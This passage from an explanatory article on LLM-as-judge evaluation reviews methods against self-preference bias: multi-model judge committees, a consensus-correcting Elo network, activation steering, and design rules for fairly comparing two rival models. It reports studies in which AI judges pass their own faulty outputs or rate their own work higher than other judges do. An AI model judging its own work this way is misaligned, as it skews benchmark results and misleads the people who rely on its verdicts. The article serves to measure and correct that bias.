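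The judges still recognised clearly better answers about as well as before. Asking them to explain their reasoning before giving a single verdict sometimes made the bias slightly worse, which fits the mixed results from other studies.

Splitting a verdict into separate judgments requires only a new prompt and somewhat longer replies. It can't help when the judge has the facts wrong, because the judge will also choose its own wrong answer for accuracy. Narrower questions don't always reduce the bias either, as Pombal and colleagues found when their judges checked one criterion at a time.

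### Committees of judges

In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Verga and colleagues proposed using several models instead of a single judge. Pombal and colleagues tested this with a committee of five judges, each from a different model family. Each judge voted on every criterion, and the majority decided.

The table shows how many times more often a model's failures passed than those of unrelated models. In the "alone" columns, the model judged its own work, and in the others, the committee judged it.

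| Model that wrote the output | Programming: alone | Programming: committee | IFEval: alone | IFEval: committee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 | 1.47 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 | 1.12 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1.30 | 1.19 |

On the programming tests, the committee significantly lowered the ratio for every model except Qwen. On IFEval, none of the changes was statistically significant, and the committee was at least as accurate as its individual members.

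GPT-5's programs still had a large advantage, but GPT-5's own vote can explain little of it. One vote in five changes the result only when the other four split evenly, so in every other case at least three other judges had passed the faulty program. This suggests that GPT-5's bugs are harder to spot. Maverick's ratio of 0.48 fits this explanation, as a weaker model's bugs are probably easier to find.

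Committees work less well when their members make the same mistakes. Pombal and colleagues looked at criteria that every model had failed, so any "pass" verdict was a mistake. The five judges made the same mistakes more often than they would have by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, would be about 0 if their mistakes were independent. It was 0.15 on the programming tests and 0.31 on IFEval, though the IFEval figure covers only 60 outputs.

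It is less clear which models belong on a committee. Pombal and colleagues ran a regression over all 2,497 possible committees of two to six judges and concluded that accurate members reduce self-preference the most, while a mix of model families helps a little. However, they describe the outcome variable as the average of the members' individual ratios, which doesn't measure the effect of voting. That average also rises with the members' accuracy, probably because GPT-5 is both the most accurate judge and the one with the highest ratio.

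A related method is to drop the criteria on which judges disagree most. When Pombal and colleagues did this with IFEval, the average self-preference fell. However, this removes many of a benchmark's hardest criteria, which may be the ones that separate the best models. It also keeps any criterion on which the judges all make the same mistake.

Larger committees of judges need more requests. Grading one model on all 48,562 HealthBench criteria, one at a time, takes 48,562 requests with one judge and about 243,000 with five.

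### Pulling scores towards a consensus

*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrects each judge's verdicts before they enter an Elo rating. In ordinary Elo, the winner of a comparison gains K × (1 − its expected share of wins) points. With K = 32 and two equally rated models, the winner gains 32 × 0.5 = 16 points and the loser drops 16.

One method uses a small neural network to adjust how much each comparison changes the models' Elo ratings. For each comparison, the network chooses a new K, the factor that scales the rating change, and turns the win into a partial win. If it sets K to 20 and counts the win as 0.7, the winner of a comparison between equally rated models gains only 20 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 4 points. The network receives numerical representations of both answers and of the judge's own answer to the same question, so it can give less weight to a win by an answer that resembles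 the judge's.

Zhang and colleagues had ten models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, answer 500 Arena-Hard requests and judge one another's answers, producing 450,000 verdicts. They then trained a network, without human labels, to move each judge's ratings towards the average of all ten judges' ordinary ratings. They tested it on 100 new prompts for which they had human ratings.

Before the correction, judges rated themselves between 21% below and 56% above the other judges' average; afterwards, the range was 15% below to 4% above. The average correlation between a judge's ratings and the human ones rose from 0.651 to 0.812. Averaging the ten judges' uncorrected ratings gave a higher correlation, 0.89, so it is probably the better choice for anyone who can run all ten. The correction network is more useful to someone who can run only one, because once trained it uses only that judge's verdicts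 and the answers.

Judges can agree more while becoming less accurate, which Zhang and colleagues call a "false consensus". When the researchers removed the judge's own answer from the network's input, the spread between the judges' ratings fell by 66.2% instead of 63.4%, but the correlation with human ratings dropped to 0.510, lower than with no correction.

Their theoretical argument has a similar limit. They model the correction as a move towards the average bias:

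new bias = α × old bias + (1 − α) × average bias

where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.5, and three judges' ratings of one model are off by +60, 0 and −30 points. The average is +10, so the new biases are +35, +5 and −10, and their total size falls from 90 to 50. If the judges are off by +60, +30 and 0, the new biases are +45, +30 and +15, and the total is still 90. The correction reduces the total only if some judges overrate the model and others underrate it. Otherwise, it moves some of the bias from the worst judges to the better ones.

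Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method could reinforce a bias that most of the judges share. Three of the ten judges are GLM models from Zhipu AI, the company where Zhang did the work. If GLM models favour one another, that preference could strongly influence the average.

### Steering the judge's internal activations

Another approach changes the model while it judges. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), by several of the researchers behind the stand-in control, uses activation steering to suppress self-preference. This technique adds a steering vector to the model's internal numbers. Ackerman and Panickssery used it to make Llama 3 claim or deny authorship.

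Researchers usually build a steering vector from contrasting examples, so poorly chosen examples can produce the wrong vector. Suppose they contrast cases in which a judge chose its own wrong answer with cases in which it did not. If the judge would have chosen any model's wrong answer in most of the first group, the vector will mainly represent confusion about hard questions. Roytburg and colleagues therefore recommend using their control to find the cases that involve self-preference before designing a correction.

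Steering could also stop a judge from choosing its own answer when that answer is better. Suppose a judge's own answer is better in 80 of 100 comparisons. The judge chooses its own answer in 76 of those 80 and in 10 of the other 20, so it is right 86 times. If steering cuts these numbers to 60 and 2, harmful self-preference falls from 50% to 10%, but the judge is right only 78 times. A study that reported only the fall in harmful self-preference would make steering look successful. The steering vector may also affect more than self-preference. Ackerman and Panickssery's vector seemed to capture the friendly manner of chat assistants as well as authorship.

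Steering adds little computation to each verdict, but it requires access to the model's internals, so a company that uses GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 through an API can't steer either model.

### What a fair comparison of two rivals requires

Suppose a buyer wants to know whether company A's model or company B's writes better answers. The buyer uses both models and two unrelated ones, C and D, as judges. Each judge scores both sets of answers from 1 to 10.

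| Judge | A's answers | B's answers | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8.4 | 7.5 | A leads by 0.9 |
| B | 7.6 | 8.3 | B leads by 0.7 |
| C | 7.8 | 7.9 | B leads by 0.1 |
| D | 7.9 | 8.0 | B leads by 0.1 |
| Average of A and B | 8.0 | 7.9 | A leads by 0.1 |
| Average of C and D | 7.85 | 7.95 | B leads by 0.1 |
| Average of all four | 7.925 | 7.925 | Tie |

The choice of judges alone can make either model the winner or produce a tie. Using both A and B as judges cancels their biases only if the biases are equal. The outside judges score B higher by 0.1 points. Compared with them, judge A shifts the result by 1.0 point in A's favour and judge B shifts it by 0.6 in B's, a net shift of 0.4 towards A. Averaged over those two judges, the shift is 0.2, which puts A ahead by 0.1. Averaged over four judges (A, B and two outside judges), it is 0.1, which produces a tie.

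**Excluding both contestants' families.** The buyer should leave out judges A and B completely, along with any other models from the two companies. If the buyer drops only the scores that A and B gave themselves, A's average is 7.77 and B's is 7.80. B's lead is then 0.03 instead of 0.1, because judge A's low score for B still counts. A contestant's family can also hide bias when it helps set the reference verdict, as GPT-5's did on Pombal and colleagues' HealthBench panel.

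This step makes the comparison cheaper by using fewer judges, but it may exclude the most capable ones. The remaining judges may still be biased. Judge C may have learned from B's outputs without the buyer knowing, or C and D may both overvalue B's style.

For code or maths, the buyer can run tests or use an answer key, which removes the judge's opinion from that part of the comparison. For open-ended answers, people can score a random sample. The sample size needed depends on what the buyer wants to find out. Suppose the difference between A's and B's scores has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across questions. The standard error of the average difference over n questions is then 1.5/√n.

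With 100 questions, the standard error is 0.15, which is small enough to show that judge A's lead of 0.9 is far too large, but not to decide whether A or B is better. The buyer would need 900 questions for a lead of 0.1 to be twice its standard error. At the dollar per question that Zheng and colleagues paid in 2023, that would cost $900 instead of $100. For professional work that takes an expert an hour per question to compare, 100 questions take 100 hours. Human raters also have their own tastes and make mistakes, so this check can still give the wrong answer.

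Removing model names from the prompt takes almost no effort. Evaluators should also remove phrases in the answers that identify the model, such as "As Claude, I...". This prevents bias from labels and reputation, but not from style or from mistakes the judge shares with the model it is judging.

**Reports should name the exact version of each judge and publish its scores separately.** They should include the prompt and explain how they handled the order of the answers. This also takes very little work. It doesn't make the scores less biased, but it lets readers remove a judge they distrust and recalculate the result. For example, the four-judge average suggests that A and B tied, but the eight separate scores show that both outside judges put B slightly ahead.
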